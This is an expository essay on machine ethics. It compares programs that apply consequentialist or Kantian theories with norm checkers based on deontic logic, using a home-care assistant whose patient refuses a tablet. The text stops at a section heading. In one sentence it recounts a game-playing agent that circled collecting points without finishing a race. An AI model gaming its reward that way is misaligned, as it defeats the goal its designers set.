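# Moral deliberation in AI systems: applying ethical theories or checking what can be derived

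## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Some AI systems now make choices that would be considered moral if a person made them, such as whether to pass on something a user said in confidence, or whether to press someone who has already said no. Researchers disagree about what a system needs to make such choices acceptably. Some build systems that reason about right and wrong. They write programs that apply an ethical theory, usually a consequentialist or deontological one (both defined below), to the case at hand, or they train a language model to go through the moral considerations before it answers. The opposing view is that such reasoning is unnecessary, and that a system can take its premises as given and check whether "this action is permitted" follows from them, much as a proof checker confirms a theorem regardless of whether the theorem is useful.

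No single work states the opposing position in quite those words, but the works that come closest imply it. They mostly describe their systems as doing a kind of ethical reasoning rather than replacing it. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) want robots to perform only actions that the robots can prove permissible, and they write of robots "deliberating" about the ethical status of what they might do. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as moral reasoning.

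### Machine ethics and alignment research

Machine ethics, the field that builds ethical theories and principles into programs, took shape in the mid-2000s. In *The status of machine ethics* (2007), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reported on a 2005 symposium where computer scientists and philosophers tried to clarify the nature of the new field. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they wrote that the field aims to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways towards their users and perhaps towards other machines. They argued that machines should represent ethical principles explicitly, and they described a program that abstracted a principle from examples of correct ethical judgements in one limited domain, then used it to guide its own behaviour. Later work divides roughly by method. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and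 Fisher (2024) distinguish top-down programs, which implement a philosophical theory, from bottom-up ones, which learn ethical behaviour from data; hybrids learn some of the theory's inputs, such as how good each outcome is.

Alignment research aims to build systems that do what people intend, and it grew out of a worry that machines might be given the wrong purpose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone using a machine they cannot interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed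 172 papers and found that publication began in earnest around 2015 and that definitions of alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. The best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not require an ethical theory. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, call the field's connection with ethics "rather weak" and note that alignment research tends to take its values from human consensus and political philosophy, partly because moral theorists do not agree.

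### A patient refuses a dose

One small case can illustrate most of the distinctions. In a version that Robohub, a robotics news site, put to readers in a survey, Annie is an elderly woman living at home with a robot whose primary duty is her safety and well-being. This includes reminding her to take her medication, and one day she refuses to take it. The Andersons programmed a small humanoid robot for much the same situation. According to AZoRobotics, a trade publication, their robot can balance the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy.

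Suppose a home-care assistant reminds a patient to take a prescribed tablet and she says no. The assistant cannot force her, but it can accept the refusal, remind her again in an hour, or notify her doctor. Accepting the refusal may leave her ill. A second reminder does little harm, unless she has asked the assistant to stop or an hour's delay matters for this drug. Notifying the doctor brings in someone who can judge the medical risk, but it also discloses something she may have wanted to keep private. The description leaves out what the tablet is for, how many doses she has missed, whether she understands what missing one does, and whether she ever agreed that the assistant could contact her doctor. Designs differ in which of these facts they need and in what form.

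### Consequentialism, deontology and moral deliberation

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which an act is right or wrong because of its outcomes. On these theories, lying to the patient about what is in the tablet is right if it would turn out better than anything else the assistant could do. Utilitarianism, the best-known member, ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare they contain. Deontology is the family on which duties or rights require or forbid some acts, even when violating those duties or rights would have better outcomes. On this view, lying about the tablet is wrong even if the lie gets the patient to swallow it and she recovers. Gabriel describes rights, in this sense, as claims that resist aggregation, meaning that small benefits to other people, however many, do not justify overriding a right.

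Writers on AI sometimes define these terms differently, which causes confusion. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe consequentialism as maximising happiness and minimising suffering, which fits utilitarianism but not consequentialist theories in general. They describe deontology as defining norms that allow or prohibit actions. Taken literally, this makes every program with a list of rules deontological, including one whose only rule is "do whatever has the best outcome". A theory is deontological because some of its requirements hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome, not because it is written as rules.

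Both families are accounts of what makes acts right, whereas in moral deliberation an agent works out what to do by identifying and weighing moral considerations. A visiting nurse deliberates when she notices that the patient sounds confused, wonders whether that makes the refusal less binding, and weighs this against the danger of a missed dose. A program may go through steps that look like hers. Calling its deliberation "simulated" leaves open whether the program understands any of the considerations it processes.

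### Derivability, validity and soundness

A statement is derivable from premises if fixed rules of inference lead from the premises to it. For example, "the assistant must notify the doctor" follows in a single step from "if the patient has missed two doses in a row, the assistant must notify the doctor" and "the patient has missed two doses in a row". This step uses modus ponens, the rule that "q" can be inferred from "if p then q" and "p". The step does not depend on what a dose or a doctor is, so it would be just as valid with nonsense words in their place. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu say that verifying a finished proof takes little more than matching each inference against an approved pattern. Their view appears in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by four researchers who keep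 their separate views.

A derivability check puts this machinery to work on actions. Let N be the norm base, meaning the set of stated obligations, permissions, prohibitions and priorities that the system reasons from, and let F be the facts supplied about the case. For an action a, the check asks whether

N ∪ F ⊢ Permitted(a)

where the symbol ⊢ means that the rules of inference lead from what stands on its left to what stands on its right. The same check can run for "required" and "forbidden". It can also come back empty on all of them. If the norm base contains nothing about repeated reminders, then neither "a second reminder is permitted" nor "a second reminder is forbidden" is derivable, and somebody has to decide beforehand what the system does with silence. Bringsjord and colleagues choose the strict option, since their robots do only what they can prove permissible, and they provide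 an interactive reasoning tool so that people can take over questions the logic does not settle. Strictness is less neutral than it sounds. An assistant that can prove nothing permissible will do nothing, and in the home-care case doing nothing amounts to accepting the refusal.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows, in the sense that the premises could not all be true and the conclusion false. The two-dose argument is valid even if the patient has never missed a dose in her life. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true as well. The two-dose argument is sound only if she really has missed two doses in a row and the assistant really ought to notify the doctor whenever that happens. (Some philosophers doubt that moral statements are true or false at all; they can read "true" as "correct by whatever standard one uses to judge norms", and the distinction survives.)

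Dennis and Fisher encountered the gap between the two while building a controller for a smart home. Their program applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. The researchers assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. Then they considered a fire at night. Turning on the lights would help people see their way out, so an effect with a negative value was a means to a good one, and the program classified the evacuation as impermissible.

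Every inference in that case was correct. The problem was a harmless-looking premise that counted the lights being on as the harm. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the electricity as a separate, later effect that plays no part in getting people out, and they add that a householder asked to approve the model might easily have missed the problem. A derivability check could not have caught it either, because the only sign of the fault was that leaving people in a burning house is a terrible answer, and that judgement came from people, not from the check. It is unclear whether people could have supplied all such judgement in advance, by testing, or whether the running system needs its own ability to notice that a conclusion is monstrous.

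### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that checking derivability is enough can mean two things. The strong derivability claim is that the premises themselves need no moral input, because no agent can consistently deny them. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) comes closest to this claim. Following the philosopher Alan Gewirth, it argues that any agent that acts on purposes and can reason is bound by a supreme moral principle, roughly that it must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, and that denying this principle is self-contradictory. Part of the appeal is that the target would not depend on what people happen to value, whereas the paper objects that alignment lacks a well-definable target because people disagree so widely. It also argues that constraints imposed from outside may weaken as a system grows more capable, while its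 rationality should only increase. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) draws on Kant to reach a similar position. It argues that unethical conduct rests on incoherent reasons, so a machine that truly acts on reasons acts ethically.

The weak derivability claim is that people supply the norms and the running system need only check what follows from them. Bringsjord and colleagues would restrict robots to actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". Deontic logic has operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". What matters for the weak claim is that people select the logic. The researchers state no preference among ethical theories and suggest that a hospital could even mix them, with a utilitarian code for doses of painkiller and a deontological one for mercy killing. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics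 and Machine Explainability* (2019) likewise takes the restrictions on a machine's behaviour from social and moral norms and from legislation.

The weak claim is neutral between consequentialism and deontology. A norm base can contain the rule that an action is permitted only if no available alternative has a better expected outcome, and a program that checks actions against that rule will estimate and compare outcomes just as a utilitarian program does. The weak claim is that people can make the moral judgement, including the choice of that rule over another, before the system runs. How much weighing is left for the running system then depends a good deal on what kind of norms they write.

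Different evidence bears on the two claims. The strong claim depends on whether one kind of philosophical argument succeeds. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reconstructs Gewirth's argument with a computer proof assistant and finds it logically valid after minor fixes. Validity is one half of soundness, and the result leaves open whether every agent must accept the premises. Observing how language models handle dilemmas would not help settle that. Such observations may matter a great deal for the weak claim, as may whether people can write a norm base that covers the cases a system will meet, whether the facts arrive in a form the rules can use, and whether a computer can finish the check in time.

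Neither claim implies the other. A hospital can use a norm checker even if no one on its staff accepts Gewirth's theory. Someone who accepts the theory still has to decide what "respect her freedom and well-being" requires when a patient refuses a tablet, since her freedom favours accepting the refusal and her well-being may not.

### Where the premises come from, who applies them, and whether the system must understand them

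The phrase "reason morally" covers several different tasks, which much of the argument about machines fails to distinguish. One is supplying the moral premises. These might come from reason alone, as in the strong claim, or from statute, a hospital's ethics committee, the patient's instructions, or a large body of examples. Gabriel argues that learning from examples does not avoid the moral choice, since somebody must still decide whose behaviour the system learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) separates deciding whether an action fits a set of rules from the question of whether the rules are justified, and a machine could make that first decision flawlessly while using rules that nobody should have adopted.

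Applying the premises to a case is a separate task. One norm might be "notify the doctor if a refusal risks serious harm". Before any inference can start, a person or the system must decide whether this refusal of this tablet risks serious harm. Deciding whether a term in a rule applies to the case at hand is called predicate classification, and its difficulty varies widely. A counter is enough to check "has missed two doses in a row". Classifying "serious harm" might require a table of drugs that a pharmacist has already drawn up, and "understands what she is refusing" may require a conversation and some sense of what would count as understanding. Nallur and colleagues, who disagree about much else, agree that it is often hard to tell when an ethical principle applies in a concrete situation. The weak claim seems easiest to challenge here. If classifying the case requires weighing moral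 considerations, and the system does the classifying, then the system is deliberating morally when it establishes the facts. If a nurse or a pharmacist does the classifying, the claim stands, although the system is then less autonomous than it appeared.

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines by their relation to ethics. As Dennis and Fisher explain his categories, an implicitly ethical system behaves well because of how its designers specified it, an explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when making decisions, and a full moral agent can decide its own criteria for right and wrong. A norm checker is explicitly ethical because its calculations use the words "permitted" and "forbidden", but it may understand neither word and handle both exactly as it would handle nonsense. Moral competence is a more demanding standard, which requires a system to produce acceptable verdicts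 for morally relevant reasons. For example, an assistant that accepts every refusal because its connection to the doctor's office is broken may do the right thing for months without being morally competent.

Even people who build these systems together disagree about whether a machine could meet such a standard. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that artificial moral agents already exist, which they present as a theorem following from their definitions of "agent", "moral agent" and "free will". Their co-authors Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis accept that the theorem follows but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by those words. The home-care assistant would do the same thing with the tablet whichever pair is right. The disagreement could matter in a case that no one foresaw when writing the norms, if understanding is what lets an agent see that its rules no longer make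 sense.

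## Programs that apply a moral theory

A program that applies a moral theory needs the theory in a form it can calculate with and a description of the case in the theory's terms. A consequentialist program needs a description that gives the predicted outcomes and a measure of how good or bad each one is. A Kantian program needs one that gives the agent's proposed action, its circumstances and its purpose. Researchers have built small working systems of both kinds since 2005, and in most of them a person writes the description.

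### Adding up pleasure and displeasure

Utilitarianism was a natural first theory to program, since the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already described it as a kind of arithmetic. At the 2005 symposium on machine ethics, the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen presented prototypes for two theories. The utilitarian one implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever is likely to produce the most pleasure, net of displeasure, with everyone affected counting equally. For each available action, the program takes as input the people affected and, for each of them, the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2, for instance), how many days it lasts and how probable it is. It multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results:

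Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Each person affected contributes to an action's total, and the action with the highest total is the right one. For example, a 20% chance of three days of moderate discomfort, rated −1, contributes −0.6 (0.2 × 3 × −1). The contents list for the AAAI symposium (AAAI, 2005) also includes the Utilibot project, a proposal for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism.

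The Andersons treat gathering these numbers as a separate problem. They think a machine that had the numbers could follow the theory at least as well as a person, because people tend to estimate instead of doing the sum, favour those close to them and overlook some of their options. They also accept two standard complaints about the theory. It can justify sacrificing one person for the others, and it is based only on future consequences, so it leaves out what people deserve for their past actions.

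Partly for these reasons they prefer the philosopher W. D. Ross's approach. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, obligations that bind unless a stronger one overrides them. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so a programmer has to find one. In *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, Badea (2022) lists W.D., a program by the Andersons and Armen, among the bottom-up systems, along with the Andersons' later programs that learn from cases. In the later work, ethicists judged how far each action in a case satisfied or violated the duties, and which action was preferable. A learning procedure then found a general principle that fitted their judgements.

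Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to taking principles from experts in this way. Ethicists disagree, and experiments suggest that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions. Showing that the experts are usually right would require valid principles to check them against, and those principles could then be programmed directly. This is a fair objection to treating expert opinion as a way of measuring what is right. It has less force against Ross, who thought that the considered convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, and that there are no better-established principles to check them against.

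### The refused tablet as a sum

The home-care case from the previous section suits this kind of calculation well if somebody supplies the figures. The figures here are invented. Suppose that serious harm to the patient has a value of −100 units. Accepting her refusal carries a 2% risk of serious harm. Reminding her in an hour lowers the risk to 0.8% but annoys her, which has a value of −0.5. Notifying the doctor lowers the risk to 0.2% but discloses something private, which has a value of −5.

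| Action | Risk of serious harm | Expected harm | Other cost | Total | Total with all risks ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2% | 2 | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Remind her in an hour | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −8.5 |
| Notify the doctor | 0.2% | 0.2 | 5 | −5.2 | −7 |

Reminding is the best option at the original risks. If the tablet is for something more dangerous and all the risks are ten times higher, notifying is best. With the risks multiplied by k, the two options have equal totals when 0.8k + 0.5 = 0.2k + 5, so the switch comes at k = 7.5. Once the risks fall below about 0.42 times the original, the annoyance of a reminder outweighs its benefit and the assistant should simply accept the refusal. Under this theory, the right response to the same patient therefore depends on the drug, which is roughly how one would want a nurse to decide too.

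The moral judgement in this example is mostly in the 5. To charge 5 for a disclosure when serious harm costs 100 is to hold that telling the doctor without her agreement is as bad as a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm. If the charge were 7, reminding would still win at ten times the risk, by −8.5 to −9. Medical data could correct the percentages, but not tell anyone whether 5 or 7 is the right price for her privacy. The running program does weigh privacy against health, in the sense that it adds the two numbers, yet whoever typed in the 5 had already decided how much privacy matters. (The sum is also short because each action has one possible bad outcome. Real consequences branch, and computing them all can become very expensive.)

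### A robot that simulates its actions first

A robot acting on its own cannot ask a user for probabilities each time it moves, so the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that predicts outcomes by simulation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the engine intercepts the robot's normal process for choosing an action, simulates every available action, and passes the predicted outcomes to a small piece of ethical logic.

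In the test scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The design scores the outcome separately for the person and the robot, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine picks from the actions that are safe by default. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the person safest. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but here it may block the person's path because a collision is less bad than a fall.

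Winfield and colleagues tried this on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, with other e-pucks playing the humans. The rescuing robot could save a "human" by moving towards it, which triggered the "human's" built-in avoidance behaviour and made it turn aside. With one "human" in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, including 9% in which it saved both. The results depended a lot on noise and on which "human" moved first, since the robot often had no time to reach both. We can learn little about the theory from these failures, because a robot can rank its options correctly and still arrive too late.

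The robots used a weighted sum rather than the if-then rule just described. Their program scored each action by combining progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and distance from them, then chose the action with the highest score. The two methods can select different actions, because a large enough gain in one term of a weighted sum makes up for a loss in another, unless the designer chooses weights that prevent it.

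When Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a program they could verify, they stayed closer to the original rule. Their version ranks types of actor by priority, with humans above robots. For the first type, it adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes under each action and discards every action that does worse than the best. It then repeats this for the next type with the remaining actions, so no benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for humans.

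Dennis and colleagues then used a model checker, software that explores every possible execution of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. This requires a finite world, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the middle, the robot can reach any square in one move, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. They did prove that whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person does not fall.

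The narrower result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem covers only people whom the robot can reach. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that the first human never falls into the hole and the second does so about 72% of the time. The robot always moves first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there the hole blocks its way to the second human, so these falls don't contradict the theorem.

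Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine independently of any particular environment. They considered every possible combination of outcomes for four abstract actions, and proved that the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if all the other actions would do so too. A proof like this is about the strongest evidence possible that a program follows its stated priorities. Those priorities have to be supplied from outside, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot work them out from first principles. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose an action that leaves only bad options afterwards. And it treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which Dennis and colleagues expect to be too simple for robots in the home, where privacy competes with the need to report, as it does in the case of the refused tablet.

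### Kant's universal law in a theorem prover

Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that one could not also will everyone to act on. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalised this rule in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which people can define a logic, state theorems in it and have the computer search for proofs. The code uses a deontic logic (a logic of obligation) with an operator meaning "A is obligatory in context B", so obligations can change with the circumstances. Singh chose Kant's theory because it seemed the easiest to formalise, and did not claim that it is the best moral theory.

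What the system judges is a maxim, the principle on which an agent takes herself to be acting. Singh represents it as three parts:

M = (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G"

An agent wills the maxim if she does A in every possible situation where C holds. The maxim is effective for her if, in every possible situation, she achieves G exactly when she wills it. If a maxim stops being effective once everybody wills it, it fails the test, and acting on it is prohibited under the formula. One example is the maxim "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". If everyone followed it, lenders would stop lending and there would be no easy money to get, so acting on it is prohibited.

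This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a bad maxim defeats its own purpose when everyone adopts it. On an older reading, a maxim is bad if the act becomes impossible when everyone adopts it. That rules out false promises, which depend on a convention that could collapse, but not violence, because people could still kill each other if everyone did it. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If everyone adopted her maxim, the act would still be possible, but she would lose the security she is counting on, since her own mother might have done the same to her.

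Singh used a tool that searches for counterexamples to check that the formula was not already a theorem of the base logic and that adding it did not produce a contradiction. The formula turned out to be inconsistent unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh had not found this condition in the philosophical literature.

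To measure faithfulness to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests, each for a property one would expect from the philosophical literature. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, and what is obligatory for one person should be obligatory for everyone. The base logic alone passed none of the tests, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Singh ran the tests while writing the code and adjusted the code to pass them, so the perfect score is unsurprising. It shows that the system meets its specification, but not whether Kant was right.

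Singh also tried the system on two dilemmas. Critics have said that Kant's ban on lying would forbid jokes. The proof that lying is prohibited defines a lie as a knowing falsehood whose goal requires that someone believe it. Its one assumption about the world is that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. It follows that universal lying defeats its own goal. A joke is also a knowing falsehood, but its goal does not require belief, and the system proves that joking is permissible.

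In the second dilemma, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that he must be hiding his intentions, so a false answer is a lie told to a liar. She argues that such lies still work when everyone tells them, because the murderer thinks nobody knows who he is. Singh's system proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions about belief were too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them. The system therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without relying on the interesting part of her argument, so I would put more weight on the lying proof. Korsgaard restricts her argument to murderers who conceal their purpose, and thinks one should refuse to answer a murderer who announces it.

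Both proofs start from a maxim that a person has already written, and the choice of maxim can decide the verdict. In an example Singh discusses, a man named John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for easy money when one's name is John Doe. This maxim passes the test, because if everyone adopted it, only people named John Doe would lie and people would go on trusting everyone else. A person's name is morally irrelevant, but Singh agrees that the system has no way to detect this, and treats the translation of real situations into maxims as an open problem.

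### Leaving part of the test to observation

Singh's assumption about trust is a factual claim that someone could investigate. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) base their proposal on separating ethical principles from factual claims of this kind. Applying an ethical principle to a plan of action yields a "test proposition" that must be true if the plan is to be ethical, and observation or machine learning then establishes whether it is true. They separate the two on the grounds that facts about what people do or prefer cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do. In the 2019 version of the paper, the stated aim is to simulate genuine human ethical reasoning.

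A plan consists of an action and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he would like it and can get away with it. Writing C for the reasons and A for the action, the plan of agent a passes the generalisation test if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and the arrow means that x regards C as justifying A. The thief must be able to rationally believe that he could still steal for the same reasons if everyone with those reasons stole. He cannot, because the shop would then install security and he would no longer get away with it. One could check this by asking shop owners what they would do. Similarly, an ambulance driver who uses the siren merely to arrive sooner must be able to rationally believe that sirens would still clear the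 road if every ambulance used one on every trip.

Kim and colleagues add two more principles. The first is a version of utilitarianism that compares only actions that pass the other tests. Its verdicts also depend on the facts. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where drivers do not expect it but may be acceptable where they do, so the same software could be ethical in one country and unethical in another. The second principle is respect for autonomy, which rules out a plan that the agent must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

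In the paper's braking example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking passes the autonomy principle's test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because hitting the pedestrian is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian had planned. This answer seems right, but the test considers only whether harm to the driver behind is certain, not how likely it is. Braking would therefore pass just as easily if a full bus were close behind, whereas a consequentialist program would at least take the risk to its passengers into account.

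The paper is a proposal and reports no trials. It does not discuss engineering, except to say that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions would have to consist of if-then rules.

### The refused tablet under a universalisation test

To apply a universalisation test, somebody has to state what the assistant would be doing and why, and then work out what would happen if every assistant did it. The test doesn't use the risks and costs that the expected-value sum requires.

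The test most clearly prohibits lying to the patient, an option that nobody wants. Suppose the assistant tells her that the tablet is only a vitamin so that she will swallow it. If all assistants did this whenever a patient refused, patients would stop believing what assistants tell them about tablets, and the lie would no longer work. Singh's system prohibits lying for much the same reason. The prohibition holds however much good the tablet would do her.

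Notifying the doctor is harder. The maxim might be "when a patient refuses a tablet, tell her doctor without asking her, so that the doctor can prevent harm". If every assistant followed it, patients might learn to hide their refusals, by pocketing the tablet for example, and doctors would find out less than before. Whether enough patients would do this is a factual question, and under Kim and colleagues' approach one could ask them. The difficulty mostly goes away if the maxim covers only patients who agreed beforehand that the assistant could call the doctor. Somebody must therefore make a moral judgment about whether the maxim should include the patient's earlier agreement.

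Accepting the refusal would probably pass the test, and so would reminding her. Singh's definition of an effective maxim does not allow for probabilities, and a reminder only makes it more likely that she takes the tablet, so the goal of the reminder would have to be something like "to give her another chance to decide". If both actions pass, the test does not determine which to choose, because it sorts maxims into prohibited and permissible without ranking the permissible ones.

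Kim and colleagues' utilitarian principle does rank the options, so the two calculations can be combined. At ten times the original risk, notifying scored −7 and reminding −8.5. If notifying without consent fails the generalisation test, it is ruled out and the assistant should remind her, although the expected harm is 1.5 units greater. A consequentialist would consider that extra harm avoidable, while a deontologist would accept it as part of having a constraint.

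### Programs that hold more than one theory

Some researchers prefer not to choose a theory in advance. Badea's system, MARS, takes the moral outlook as an input. A user lists the values at stake, sorts them into layers of importance, and marks whether each action promotes a value (+1), demotes it (−1) or does not affect it (0). One version of the program adds up each action's marks within the top layer and chooses the action with the higher sum, moving down a layer only if there is a tie.

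Badea demonstrates this on a case from the literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die without it, but he could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life and demotes Carla's life and her property rights. If Hal's life is alone in the top layer, the program recommends taking the insulin. If both lives are in the top layer, they cancel out, so the program decides on property rights and recommends not taking it. The change in ranking reverses the verdict by design, so whoever sets the layers in effect decides the case.

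Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, propose a system that combines several moral theories. They took the idea from philosophers who suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is true might imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. In the automated version the delegates are language models, one each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character traits they express. Each delegate has a generator, which writes an answer in line with its theory; a modifier, which revises the other delegates' answers; and an evaluator, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for agreement with its theory. Each answer passes from delegate to delegate until all the others have revised it. The evaluators then score the results, and the system weights each score by the user's credence in that theory and selects the answer with the highest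 total.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people stranded on a desert island with too little food. The deontologist starts with equal shares, the utilitarian with shares based on what each person can contribute to the group's survival, and the virtue ethicist with giving to those in need. After two rounds of changes, one of the answers gives everyone a portion, with priority for the needy, and uses what remains to reward productive work. Since a modifier could do well by abandoning its own theory and satisfying the others, the training scheme gives a bonus for winning only if the delegate's own evaluator still rates the answer as acceptable.

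They tested only the evaluators. They gave three chatbots of the time (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 moral questions with answers, along with the scores people had given each answer under the three theories, and asked them to score the answers to 20 new questions. For comparison, the same chatbots gave each answer a single moral score, without examples. With three scores, the total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT, an average reduction of 57.3%.

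Ouwerx and colleagues take this as strong evidence that evaluators of this kind are closer to human ethics. I doubt it shows that much, because the three-score version had 40 examples to learn from and the other had none. A single score also cannot match three different targets. One of the examples is the claim that lying to prevent harm is acceptable. People scored it 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics, so even the best single score would have a total squared error of about 0.53 on that item. The experiment does suggest that the chatbots of 2023 could learn, from a few dozen examples, roughly how a person would score an answer under each theory. The study did not test whether delegates reach better answers by revising each other's work.

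### Correct by whose standard

Badea considers a system correct if it makes "the decision which we want it to", and he checks this on examples whose expected answers are already in the literature. The other builders also test against expected answers, whether these come from Korsgaard or from a list of scores. This is reasonable for a first prototype, but the tests leave out cases without an agreed answer, which are the ones where people most need help.

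Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, report that most work on implementing machine ethics has been evaluated only informally or not at all. They deliberately did not choose a moral theory for their own system, whose test case is a care robot with a patient who refuses her medicine. The system's rules use fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, to estimate the risk of harm based on the patient's mental condition and the severity of her illness. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again at once if it is high.

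The rules passed the structural checks, with no loops, gaps or contradictions. Dyoub and Lisi then compared them with a reference model meant to express what domain experts would want, and found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added these consequences, the system passed one of two numerical checks. It failed the other because it supported "try again later" to a degree of only 0.64, when the check required more than 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi found both problems in a system with only two input variables and three possible actions.

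A working prototype shows that a computer can run a moral theory, or at least one reading of it. A theorem prover or model checker can also show that the program follows that reading in every case the formal model covers. Neither result gives much reason to trust the program's verdict on a case its designers did not consider. Dennis and Fisher's smart-home controller applied the principle of double effect exactly as written and ruled out leaving a burning house. They discovered this because they had thought to test a fire scenario.

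## Programs that check actions against stated norms

Norm checkers put the weak derivability claim into practice. In the usual design, another program proposes an action and the checker allows or blocks it. The proposing program can be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, because only the proposed action has to pass the check.

The approach depends on people being able to write norms that a program can reason with. This is difficult because the obvious logic for expressing norms fails when two duties conflict or someone breaks a rule.

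### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where Op means "it is obligatory that p". Here p can be any statement, such as "the assistant notifies the doctor". Two more operators follow by definition. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (Fp = O¬p), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p). The simplest version, standard deontic logic, has two axioms about obligation:

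K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

K carries obligations along implications, so if the assistant must notify the doctor, and must log the call if it notifies, then it must log the call. D rules out contradictory obligations. The logic also makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd but requires nothing of anyone, since nobody can make a logical truth false. We can picture this by marking some of the ways things could go as ideal. Op is then true if p holds in all the ideal ones.

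Given a norm base, some facts and a question such as "must the assistant log the call?", a theorem prover searches for a chain of inferences that ends in the answer. Many provers do this by assuming the answer is false and looking for a contradiction. A model finder instead searches for a situation in which the norms and facts all hold but the answer is false. If it finds one, the answer does not follow. Permissions must also be proved, so a norm base that does not mention reminders does not permit them.

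Even a consistent norm base has strange consequences in this logic. If the assistant must notify the doctor, then it must also "notify the doctor or tell the neighbours", because the first statement implies the second. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941 with the example that if someone ought to post a letter, they ought to post it or burn it. A program that checked derived obligations one at a time could count this one as satisfied if the assistant told the neighbours. The original duty would remain, though, so a checker that tests an action against every obligation would find that the doctor had not been notified.

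### When duties conflict, or someone has broken one

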